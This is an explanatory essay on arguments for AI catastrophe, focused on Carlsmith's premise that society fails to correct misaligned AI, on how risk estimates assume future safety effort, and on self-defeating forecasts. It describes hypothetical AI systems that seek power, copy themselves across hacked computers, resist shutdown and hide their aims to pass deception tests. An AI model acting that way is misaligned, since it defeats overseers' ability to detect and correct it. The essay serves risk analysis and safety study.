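# Societal response and correction in arguments for AI catastrophe

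## The correction step and its place in the argument

Researchers who worry that advanced artificial intelligence could do irreversible harm to humanity usually argue in steps. People learn to build AI systems that can plan and act at a very high level, and they deploy them. Some of the systems pursue things their makers never wanted, and the damage grows until nobody can undo it. The correction step comes partway through this argument and concerns people more than machines. It is about whether anyone would notice a system misbehaving and stop it in time.

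The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, works through the whole argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He starts from misaligned AI, a system whose objectives lead it to behave in ways its designers did not intend. The fault is in the system's aims, and it may pursue them very competently, like an employee who steals from the company skillfully rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

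Most misalignment would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, although its designers wanted town B to have some too. That could do real harm in town B without affecting the rest of the world. The danger he has in mind requires power-seeking, in which an AI system tries to gain or keep influence or resources that people did not mean it to have. The grid controller would be power-seeking if it hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations or resisted engineers' attempts to take it off the grid.

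A system might seek power because power helps with almost any objective. With money, computing resources and a guarantee of not being switched off, it can do more of whatever it aims at. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that its leading defenses do not establish the strong version that the argument for catastrophe needs. If he is right, the argument lacks support before it reaches the correction step, and the later steps matter only to someone who thinks that some capable systems will seek power anyway.

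Power-seeking is also why correction is in doubt. A system that seeks power may work against the people trying to stop it, and may do so with more skill than they have. A crashed plane does not resist the people dealing with it, and neither does nuclear contamination, though it is hard to clean up. If all AI failures were passive in this way, Carlsmith writes, it would be much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain them before they became enormous.

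The argument ends with disempowerment, in which nearly all humans permanently lose control over their collective future. This does not require a single AI ruler, just as humans as a group dominate chimpanzees although no one human governs the world. Disempowerment would probably be an existential catastrophe, though it is not one by definition. An existential catastrophe is an event, such as extinction, that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term prospects.

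### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith decomposes the argument into premises and assigns each a conditional probability, which is the probability that it is true if the earlier premises are true.

Suppose a traveler has to change planes and fears spending the night in the wrong city. Her first flight has a 20% chance of landing an hour late. If it does, she has a 50% chance of missing the second. If she misses it, there is a 40% chance that no later flight can take her that evening. The chance of the whole sequence is 20% × 50% × 40%, or 4%.

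The 50% applies only to days when her first flight lands late. On an ordinary day she almost never misses a connection. The 40% must also reflect the conditions on those days. Delays often come from storms, and a storm that held up her first flight may have grounded the evening flights too, so she is least likely to get a later flight on the days when she needs one. The later flight corresponds to correction in the argument about AI. A forecaster needs to estimate the chance that people regain control in a world where several things have already gone wrong, and people's success rate with ordinary technical faults may be a poor guide to that chance.

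Carlsmith's premises all concern the period up to 2070. The last column of the table multiplies his numbers together as they accumulate.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them. | 65% | 65% |
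| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
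| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives his headline figure of about 5%. Premise 5, the correction premise, is that correction fails. Keeping the other five numbers the same, a forecaster who thought correction hopeless at that stage would raise premise 5 to 100% and get about 13%. One who gave correction a 90% chance of success would lower it to 10% and get a little over 1%.

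In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation, but he restates the premises as unconditional claims. This is convenient for examining them one at a time, though multiplying their probabilities requires restoring the conditions.

Carlsmith treats these numbers as rough. When he assigned low and high values to every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate shifted between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for that.

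In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he said that he had raised his probabilities, especially for premises 2 to 5, and that his overall estimate was now above 10%. He gave the same figure in a note added to the 2021 report in May 2022. He had not settled on a new probability for each premise, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from doubts about correction and how much from other changes, such as a stronger expectation that companies will want such systems.

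Other people's overall estimates vary widely. Carlsmith told the same audience that some reviewers of the report put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 70% or 80%, while others put it very low. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who worked out his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. He attributed the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and added that it was tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Both points seem right. A difference of one percentage point between two such estimates means little, but readers who accept the rest of the argument can still disagree about remedies.

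### What counts as correction

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system starting to seek or hold on to power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. It is not correction if people notice but fail to prevent this, or if the system fails to gain power through its own incompetence while nobody is watching.

In his easy case, a laboratory sees one of its systems try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. This is easy because the people who notice the problem own the system, know which machines it runs on and have the authority to turn it off, and doing so only delays a project.

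In Carlsmith's hard case, a system has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. Most of the machines belong to people who don't know anything is wrong and who live under different governments. Removing nearly all the copies may achieve little if the remaining ones can spread again. Carlsmith mentions a technological "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers, as an extreme remedy for a system with too many backup copies to hunt down. People might be able to do that and still refuse because of what they would lose.

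Correction can also succeed only in part. If people cannot remove a power-seeking system, or are unwilling to make the sacrifices needed, they might keep some power by confining the system to a limited domain or compromising with it. Carlsmith regards such a situation as already dire and doubts that it would last, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power. Even so, premise 5 would be false as long as the arrangement held.

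The 60% chance Carlsmith gives to premise 5 being false therefore covers more than successful correction. Misaligned systems might also be too weak to get very far, or they might obstruct one another by competing for the same resources. He stresses that the outcome depends on both how capable a system is and how much opposition it meets, and that this opposition would by then include better monitoring tools, some of them built with AI.

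Correction can also mean more than stopping one system. A company that shuts down a misbehaving system and then trains another by the same method has corrected only that incident. On Carlsmith's account, people would have to keep the problem from recurring to avert catastrophe, which probably means changing at least one of its causes: the technical difficulty of making such systems safe, the strong incentives to use them anyway, or the large number of actors able to take that risk. He thinks humanity's corrective efforts "might well" be enough, but are not guaranteed to be.

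### Three places for a human response

Only premise 5 explicitly describes a failure of correction, but people react to a dangerous technology before it does a trillion dollars of damage, so correction can also affect the earlier premises. Carlsmith mentions human reactions in his comments on his probabilities for premises 3, 4 and 5.

**Before deployment.** A company can decline to release a system it does not trust. In the 2022 talk, Carlsmith imagines a cleaning robot that kills its owners' cats. He does not expect a world full of such robots, because the manufacturer would notice the defect before selling any, or recall them soon after. Testing, liability, regulation and fear of a public backlash make a doubtful system less attractive to deploy, so they bear on premise 3. The Bitcoin-wallet case is another example of correction before deployment, and it shows that correction in Carlsmith's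 sense can happen long before premise 5 comes into play.

A response at this stage can be broader than a decision about one product. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which Carlsmith wrote after joining the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Safety progress means learning to make advanced systems safe, and capability restraint means slowing or halting their development. Carlsmith had explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he wants investment in both, because many forms of restraint give safety work more time. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until developers have shared safety bars. His hope is weak evidence about what OpenAI's competitors will do, but it is an example of someone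 in the industry reacting to a danger before the worst of it arrives.

**After early failures.** Weaker systems are easier to stop and worse at judging when they will be caught. So if misaligned power-seeking is a real tendency, it may well show up first in systems that people can still control. A warning shot is a failure serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to be contained. Carlsmith's examples range from a system that breaks out of a laboratory and steals cryptocurrency to one that kills people. His threshold for premise 4 is far higher, above even the costs of Hurricane Katrina and Chernobyl, which he puts at about $160 billion and $770 billion in 2021 dollars. The world could therefore go through several alarming incidents without premise 4 becoming true, and a good enough response to them would keep it from ever becoming true. Carlsmith gives this possibility some weight,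 though he doubts that warnings alone will suffice.

**After large-scale harm.** Premise 5 starts from the harm in premise 4, more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith expects that major incidents would set off wider reactions, such as product recalls, new laws, changed safety standards, international agreements, and perhaps large-scale bans on certain automated systems that would have seemed out of the question before. He notes that people have held back from some technologies more than simple incentives would predict. Accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, nuclear weapons have spread less than he thinks he would have guessed in 1950, and people have refrained from human cloning mainly on ethical grounds. None of these technologies was trying to get around the restrictions, so the comparison is stronger evidence that societies can act together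 than that acting together would work against a capable adversary.

The borders between these stages depend partly on how one divides the argument. In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses it into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. The final 20% covers everything from the first deployment of a misaligned system to the catastrophe itself, so it includes reactions both to early failures and to a trillion-dollar disaster. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, into claims closely related to Carlsmith's but not identical to them. The choice of division affects which probability a forecaster should lower after a new law or a sudden loss of public trust.

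The multiplication also doesn't specify how much safety work people will have done by the time a system misbehaves. A 40% chance that correction fails could be an estimate for a world where effort stays at its present level, or an average that includes worlds where governments and companies do much more. It also doesn't specify what correction takes in practice, which includes detecting the behavior, agreeing on what it means and acting before the system is beyond control. Who has to be corrected matters too, because if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, good conduct by all the others may not help. Finally, the same regulation or public alarm could lower the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5, so a forecaster can easily leave it out of all three, or lower each one as though for a separate reason.

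## What an estimate assumes about future safety effort

Carlsmith expected accidents to provoke a reaction, so his 5% is most naturally read as a forecast of what will actually happen, including how people respond. But another forecaster could use the same six premises, suppose that safety effort does not increase from today's level, and get a much higher number without disagreeing with him about anything.

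### Three estimates of the same danger

A no-added-effort estimate is the probability of catastrophe if safety effort does not rise above a stated baseline, such as this year's number of safety researchers. A business-as-usual estimate assumes that existing trends and habits continue. A growing budget keeps growing and engineers keep repairing faults that annoy customers, but nobody does more because they have become more alarmed. An all-things-considered estimate averages over every response people might make, weighted by how likely each one is.

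Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 40% if people add no effort, 15% if they add a moderate amount and 5% if they add a great deal. She thinks the chances of these responses are 20%, 50% and 30%. Her all-things-considered estimate is

0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 15% + 0.3 × 5% = 8% + 7.5% + 1.5% = 17%.

She can tell one journalist 40% and another 17% without contradicting herself, because the first figure assumes nobody adds any safety effort and the second averages over the levels of effort she considers possible. If she thinks present trends amount to a moderate effort, her business-as-usual estimate is 15%. Nearly half of the 17% comes from the case where nobody adds any effort, although she gives that case only a one-in-five chance.

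The average also affects how she should react to news. If she learns that the response will be moderate, her estimate falls only from 17% to 15%, because she mostly expected that already. A strong response would lower it to 5% and no response would raise it to 40%, provided the response doesn't change her view of the danger itself. So a new safety law should lower an all-things-considered estimate only to the extent that it goes beyond what the forecaster expected.

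Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is unusually explicit about his assumptions in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and at 1 in 10 for unaligned AI alone. He explained that he had allowed for people coming to take the risks seriously and working to reduce them, and that his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove before pulling the trigger. Taken literally, that makes the total risk 1 in 3 if nobody reacts. The comparison covers all the risks together, so doubling the 1 in 10 for AI would be a guess, since people may respond better or worse to AI than to engineered diseases.

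In a podcast interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord divided his 10% estimate for AI catastrophe into two parts. He saw a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. The 20% already accounts for people's efforts to control the technology, so reducing it to allow for regulation would count regulation twice.

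In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed his estimates. By then 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Britain, and the British and American governments had each founded an AI safety institute. He counted the improved governance as good and the intensified race among the largest technology companies as bad, and he said that none of his estimates had moved very far. That is reasonable if he already expected governments to act. But he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, so a real but modest change would not show.

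### Added to what, and by whom

Ord uses "business as usual" for a world where concern and resources stay where they are today. Others use it for a world where present trends continue, and the gap between the two can be large. If 1,000 people worked on AI safety now and their number grew by 30% a year, there would be nearly 14,000 in ten years. "No additional effort" could describe either a field of 1,000 people or one of 14,000.

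The phrase also leaves open whose effort it refers to. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), interviewer Asya Bergal asked Shah how likely things were to go well by default, without additional intervention "by us doing safety research or something like that". He answered 80 to 90%, then settled on something nearer 90%. The written summary gives this as a chance of about 90% that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against people, even without additional intervention from current longtermists. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, included many of the people then worried about AI catastrophe. The post that announced the interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, shortened the claim to a chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention.

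A reader compared the three wordings in the comments. Shah replied that the longtermist version was the best of them, and that the number covered only AI systems whose goals bring them into conflict with people. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, saying that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%.

Shah was assuming that a great many people would work on safety, though the shortened version suggests a world where nobody does. He was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually and fail in small ways first, with ordinary AI researchers fixing the faults as they appeared. As evidence he cited research on fairness, which grew quickly once people noticed AI systems treating some groups unfairly. He also expected developers to be careful for their own sake, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. His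 90% therefore excludes added effort by one small community but includes whatever everyone else is likely to do.

In the interview, Shah said he would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% or more if AI went from below human level to far beyond it within a week, though he trusted this figure even less than his others. Such a sudden takeoff would leave people outside the safety community no time to act, but it would change other things as well, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of losing their response. Still, the gap between 10% and 70% suggests that much of his optimism depends on correction by those people.

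Shah's baseline also includes ordinary commercial debugging. A company that retrains an assistant because it lies to customers may only be protecting its sales, but it learns something about preventing deception. If a forecaster counts this work as safety effort, holding safety effort constant means assuming that debugging won't increase, even if companies sell more systems. If she counts it as product development, it grows with the industry. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore give very different estimates of the risk without added safety effort.

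"Strong safety effort" is also ambiguous because it could mean that people try hard or that they succeed, and a risk estimate can be many times higher in the first case. In a later online exchange, Shah tried to convert his number into an all-things-considered one. He supposed that longtermists' work would halve the risk, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20. A surprisingly large amount of work might bring it to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, because extra research has diminishing returns, whereas very successful work might bring it to 1 in 1,000. He said the 1 in 20 was very made up. After growing more pessimistic about sudden jumps in capability, he added about five percentage points to the estimate without longtermists and about four to the estimate with them, but the contrast between more work and successful work remains.

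His later estimate of 3–4% for Carlsmith's argument is harder to compare with the 90%. It covers only the period up to 2070 and includes no condition about longtermists, so the difference between the two numbers would not show what longtermists contribute.

The event described in a survey question can also include an assumption about safety effort. In 2021 Rob Bensinger sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. He published the wording in advance, in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. The first question was how likely it was that the future would lose a drastic share of its potential value because humanity had not done "enough technical AI safety research". The second was about the same loss, but caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

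The first question asks for the all-things-considered probability of one kind of failure, a catastrophe that more research would have prevented, and not for the probability of catastrophe if humanity does no more research. A catastrophe would count even if humanity did a hundred times as much research as now, as long as an even larger effort would have prevented it. If humanity did no more research and got lucky, that would not count. The forecaster in the worked example, if she meant the same outcome as Bensinger, could therefore answer at most 17%, although her estimate assuming no added effort is 40%.

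One respondent, who answered 68% to the first question and 63% to the second, was unsure whether the first covered failures to apply research, and decided to include cases where some people do enough research and others ignore it. Another answered 30% and 50%, which makes sense if this person feared some disasters that technical research would not prevent. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger urged caution in interpreting the results, partly because people's views may have affected whether they replied and partly because the aggregate numbers leave out the many caveats they attached.

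*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post arguing for conditional predictions, attributes at least some of the wide disagreement over AI risk to forecasters' unstated assumptions, with some assuming heavy spending on safety or strict regulation and others assuming neither. That seems plausible given how much difference a few words made in Shah's case, though the post does not measure the effect. Forecasters also disagree for other reasons. Shah said that his number differed greatly from the philosopher Will MacAskill's, and that when they discussed it, they agreed about most things except how to combine the considerations into a number.

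### Forecasts for a world nobody expects

Epidemiologists often publish estimates for conditions they think unlikely. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 16 March 2020) projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments imposed no control measures and nobody changed their behavior. The Imperial College London team did not expect this to happen, and wrote in the same report that large spontaneous changes in behavior were highly likely even if governments ordered nothing.

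The UK government's *Potential impact of behavioural and social interventions on a Covid-19 epidemic* (2020) had made a similar allowance a week earlier. Its reasonable worst case assumed no mitigating measures, but it added that people might make the epidemic milder by changing their behavior without government intervention. "No intervention" by the government was thus compatible with a considerable response by the public, much as "no intervention by longtermists" is compatible with a considerable response by everyone else.

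Imperial's modelers were also advising the government whose inaction they had assumed. *COVID-19*, Imperial College London's announcement of the report, described their data as informing current government policy, so the projection may have helped to prevent what it described. Ten days later, a claim spread online that Neil Ferguson, the lead author, had drastically revised his model. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, collected replies from experts who called the claim false. Ferguson now expected hospitals to cope because restrictions should have cut transmission and the country was adding intensive care beds. A new Imperial report on 26 March reinforced the original projections. The actual death toll can't test the projection of 510,000 deaths, because that projection assumed people would not stay at home, and many did.

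The comparison with AI is limited because Ferguson's team could use estimates of how fast the virus spread and how often it killed to calculate the course of an epidemic with no response. The hard part was predicting what people would do. Nobody has such measurements for misaligned AI, so estimates of AI risk that assume no added safety effort and all-things-considered estimates are both personal judgments.

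Forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities need the same care. The AI Futures Project tries to predict the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, but readers could not tell whether that date allowed for governments slowing AI progress. The group acknowledged the problem in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Its forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which the group considers more informative than guessing how much slowing there will be.

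These forecasts give dates rather than probabilities of catastrophe, but a catastrophe estimate that relies on them also assumes that development continues at full speed. If a treaty, or voluntary slowdowns of the kind Pachocki hopes for, delayed the automated coder until 2032, that would not make the forecast wrong. One of the group's forecasters lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% and called the result "all-things-considered," but the adjustment mostly accounted for weaknesses in the model and unknown obstacles. The 60% is still conditional on full speed.

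Developing AI at full speed can still include safety work. The same forecaster thinks it plausible that alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, will become the bottleneck for automated coding. If so, companies that want automated coding would have to do more alignment work to achieve it.

### Learning that nobody acted

Supposing that people do nothing about a danger leads to a different probability of disaster than learning that they did nothing, because people usually have reasons for what they do. If everyone in a theater stayed seated during a fire, many of them would die. But someone who hears that everyone in a theater stayed seated will probably conclude that there was no fire, or that nobody could see the smoke.

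Ord makes a related distinction between causal and evidential changes in risk over time. He says action against climate change lowered humanity's emissions and so lowered the risk, which is a causal change. Scientists also narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He calls this change evidential, because it made extreme warming look less likely without changing the climate. For AI, supposing that nobody acts is like asking about the causal effect of emissions, while learning that nobody acted also gives evidence about how dangerous AI was to begin with.

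The worked example shows how large the difference might be. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. If it is, the risk of catastrophe is 80% with no added safety effort, 30% with a moderate effort and 10% with a strong one. If it is not, the risk is zero. Averaging the two cases gives overall risks of 40%, 15% and 5%, as before.

Now suppose that people can usually see the danger when it is real. If the danger is real, there is a 4% chance that nobody acts, a 50% chance of a moderate response and a 46% chance of a strong one. If it is not real, the chances are 36%, 50% and 14%. The three responses keep their overall probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, but the 20% now consists of a 2% chance that the danger is real and nobody acts, and an 18% chance that it is not real and nobody acts. So when the forecaster learns that nobody acted, her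 probability that the danger is real drops from 50% to 10%, and the risk of catastrophe becomes 10% × 80%, or 8%.

Inaction could instead be evidence of danger, because an AI system able to do great harm might also be able to look safe. Swapping the two sets of chances, so that nobody acts 36% of the time when the danger is real and 4% of the time when it is not, gives a 90% probability of real danger and a 72% risk of catastrophe.

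| How the response relates to the danger | Risk, supposing nobody acts | Risk, on learning that nobody acted | All-things-considered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People respond equally whether or not the danger is real | 40% | 40% | 17% |
| People respond more when the danger is real | 40% | 8% | 11.4% |
| Real danger is hidden, so people respond less | 40% | 72% | 22.6% |

The last column also shows that the simple calculation of 17% is correct only if the response and the danger are unrelated, because it multiplied the risk under each response by the chance of that response. The true average is lower if people tend to act where it matters most, and higher if the worst dangers are also the best hidden.

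Shah's view is close to the middle row. He thinks that if AI led to extinction, it would almost certainly be by deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a system doing this earlier in a less harmful case. His interviewers raised the possibility in the bottom row, where AI systems fail in ways that people don't recognize. The disagreement is about how visible the danger will be, which affects how reassuring it is when a quiet period passes with little government action.

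### Prediction and choice

The all-things-considered estimate is the right one for prediction. Someone deciding how much to save for old age, or an insurer deciding which policies to write, wants to know what will happen, including how people will react. A no-added-effort estimate would mislead them, just as the 510,000 figure misled anyone who took it for the expected number of British deaths.

Deciding where to put effort requires comparing the risk if one acts with the risk if one doesn't, given what other people would do in each case. Suppose a donor could raise the chance of a strong response by ten percentage points, and the response is unrelated to how dangerous AI is. If those ten points came from the chance of a moderate response, the total risk would fall from 17% to 16%. If they came from the chance of no response, it would fall to 13.5%, a reduction three and a half times as large.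 The donor could not work this out from the 17% or the 40% alone.

The right baseline therefore depends on who is making the decision. AI Impacts' interviewers wanted to know whether work on making advanced AI safer was extremely valuable. A longtermist deciding whether to do that work needs an estimate of the risk without longtermists' efforts, which Shah gave. A government deciding whether to pass a law needs an estimate of what companies and researchers will do without it. A forecast that assumes the fastest feasible progress is useful to a government considering whether to slow AI down, but less useful to a student who wants to know what jobs will exist in 2032.

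According to Shah, Ord thinks unconditional estimates are clearer because it is usually unclear what exactly one is conditioning on, although he liked the phrase "without action from longtermists". Most baselines are vague, which supports his view. But an unconditional estimate doesn't show how much the risk depends on people's response. Two people may both say 17%, one because she thinks the risk is 17% whatever anyone does, and the other because she thinks it is 40% without a response and expects a fairly good one. They would give a government very different advice. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* also argues for conditional estimates, because they show decision-makers how much difference they could make. A practical solution is to publish both estimates and state whose effort the baseline holds fixed and at what level.

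Decision-makers also need to know what the risk would be if people were to respond. The risk estimated after learning that people did respond can badly mislead them. Suppose people respond more when the danger is real, and that going from no added effort to a strong one cuts the risk from 40% to 5%. If a forecaster learns that nobody acted, she puts the risk at 8%. If she learns that people made a strong effort, she becomes 77% confident that the danger was real, and since a strong effort leaves a 10% risk in that case, she puts the risk at 7.7%. Someone who compared only the 8% and 7.7% estimates would wrongly conclude that safety work makes almost no difference.

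## Sleepwalk bias and forecasts that change their own outcome

An all-things-considered estimate depends on the forecaster's guess about how people will respond. If she gives a strong response a 30% chance when it has a 60% chance, her estimate of the risk will be too high, even if she has judged the technology perfectly. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the researcher Stefan Schubert argued that people often misjudge the response, and mostly underestimate it. He called this sleepwalk bias, because the people in such predictions seem to sleepwalk into disaster.

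### Schubert's argument

Schubert starts with predictions that did not come true. Karl Marx expected the ruling classes to fail to avert a bloody revolution. Later writers predicted environmental disasters and shortages of natural resources. In the 1990s many people feared Y2K, a fault in computer programs that stored years as two digits and might therefore read 2000 as 1900. Schubert claims that most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity. In his view, the predictors saw a real danger but overlooked how people would respond to it. He concludes that people too often assume others will let a disaster happen.

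Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. Anyone can divide the known reserves of a metal by annual use, but estimating how miners, engineers and customers will respond as the price rises takes much more thought. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. He defines a prediction as what someone would bet on, and a warning as what they think will happen unless people take appropriate action. A no-added-effort estimate is a warning in this sense. The confusion makes a reasonable warning sound like an overly gloomy prediction.

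They may also have a motive for blurring the two. Everyone knows that people will take some action, so the warning "if nobody acts, there will be a disaster" may not move anyone. Saying that a disaster is likely is more alarming. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a similar temptation among climate scientists, who are usually more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. They worry that forecasts that allow for society's adaptation would reduce the concern that drives that adaptation.

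Schubert argues that if the bias is common, it would be unsurprising if people who worry about existential risk had it too, which would make them somewhat too worried. He calls this a pro tanto reason, meaning that other reasons may outweigh it. He also acknowledges that these people have thought about the subject a great deal and may have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it.

A reader compared Schubert's view to a "law" proposed by *Dilbert* cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that he was claiming much less. People might have sleepwalk bias and still be too optimistic about existential risk overall, because of other, stronger considerations. He also thought it would be dangerous to reduce efforts because of his argument, since optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating.

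### The forecast that stays true once announced

A prediction defeats itself when people who hear it act in ways that make it false. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 40% if nobody is worried. If a respected forecaster announces a risk of f, people take precautions, and the true risk becomes 0.4 × (1 − 1.5f).

If she announces 40%, the risk falls to 16%. If she announces 16% instead, people worry less and the risk is 30.4%. Either announcement becomes wrong once people believe it. To be right, she needs a number that equals the risk it produces:

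f = 0.4 × (1 − 1.5f) = 0.4 − 0.6f, so 1.6f = 0.4 and f = 0.25.

| Risk she announces | Risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 16% | 30.4% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 4% |

Mathematicians call 25% a fixed point. She could also reach it by trial and error, announcing in each round the risk that her previous announcement produced. Starting from 40%, she would go to 16%, 30.4%, 21.8% and 26.9%, getting closer to 25% each time. This works only if the public's reaction is mild enough. If the formula were 0.4 × (1 − 3f), with zero as the lowest possible risk, the fixed point would be about 18%. But announcing 40% would cut the risk to zero, and announcing zero would bring it back to 40%, so she would alternate between the two and never reach 18%.

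A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* pointed out that a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct once announced, always exists if the true probability changes continuously with the announced one. This holds even for many forecasts announced together. But a fixed point may not exist if the response jumps. Suppose a government acts only on forecasts above 20%, and its action cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. Any announcement up to 20% leaves the risk at 40%, and any higher one reduces it to 10%, so no announced number can be right. The forecaster can still truthfully say that the risk is 10% if the government acts and 40% if it doesn't.

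An inaccurate forecast can reduce the risk more than an accurate one. A forecaster who cared only about safety would do better to announce 60% than 25%, as long as people believed her. If they learned to discount her forecasts, the 1.5 in the formula might fall to 0.5, and announcing 60% would leave a risk of 28%, higher than the 25% she could have achieved by being honest and keeping her reputation. Falsely reassuring people also increases the risk, since announcing 5% produces a risk of 37%.

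An accurate forecast doesn't have to make people relax if they understand that it already factors in their expected effort. When forecasters expected Liverpool to win a football match, Mohamed Salah, the team's star forward, did not conclude that scoring was unnecessary.

### Regulation by default

Schubert wrote when governments were paying little attention to advanced AI. By November 2023 that had changed, and Matthew Barnett, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, argued that many stories about AI catastrophe had wrongly assumed that humanity would pay little attention. One of his examples was a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which AI helps a malicious person make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets such incidents as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect many more after one happens. He thought harm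 from a new and poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

Barnett pointed to the reaction that had already occurred. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Congress had held hearings, Britain had convened a summit, leading AI scientists had publicly warned of extinction, and an open letter had called for a pause in AI development. AI had done little harm by then and had hardly affected the economy. Barnett thought the timing suggested that impressive new language models had prompted the reaction, rather than a special push from effective altruists, many of whom worried about AI. He expected rules to become stricter as systems became more capable.

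He also estimated a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, such as rigorous testing in a simulation or having a separate "lie detector" model check a system's answers. He did not claim that such tests would be foolproof. A forecaster could accept his estimate and still doubt that correction will succeed, because a system that is better at hiding its aims than the testers are at finding them might pass the required tests.

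Some readers replied that people worried about AI catastrophe had worked hard to bring about the 2023 policies, and that the lesson was to do more of the same. One commenter suggested looking at places where these people had less influence. China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes by then, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act before most people had heard of existential risk from AI. But key parts of Biden's order appeared to reflect fears of catastrophe, and the commenter thought that without those fears the order would have looked more like the administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

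This evidence supports Barnett on regulation in general, but it gives him less support on rules aimed at a system that deceives its makers, which matter most for correction. Barnett concluded that safety advocates should put less effort into getting regulation passed and more into making it well designed. If the catastrophe-focused rules depended on advocacy, and advocates stopped pushing for them because they expected them anyway, his forecast could defeat itself in the way Schubert feared.

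President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. This weakens Barnett's best piece of evidence, although his forecast runs to 2035 and never depended on one document. It also shows that a response can be reversed without AI having become any safer. If a law on deceptive AI has an 80% chance of passing and, once passed, a 60% chance of still being in force when it is needed, then the chance that it will be in force when needed is only 48%.

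### The record of restraint

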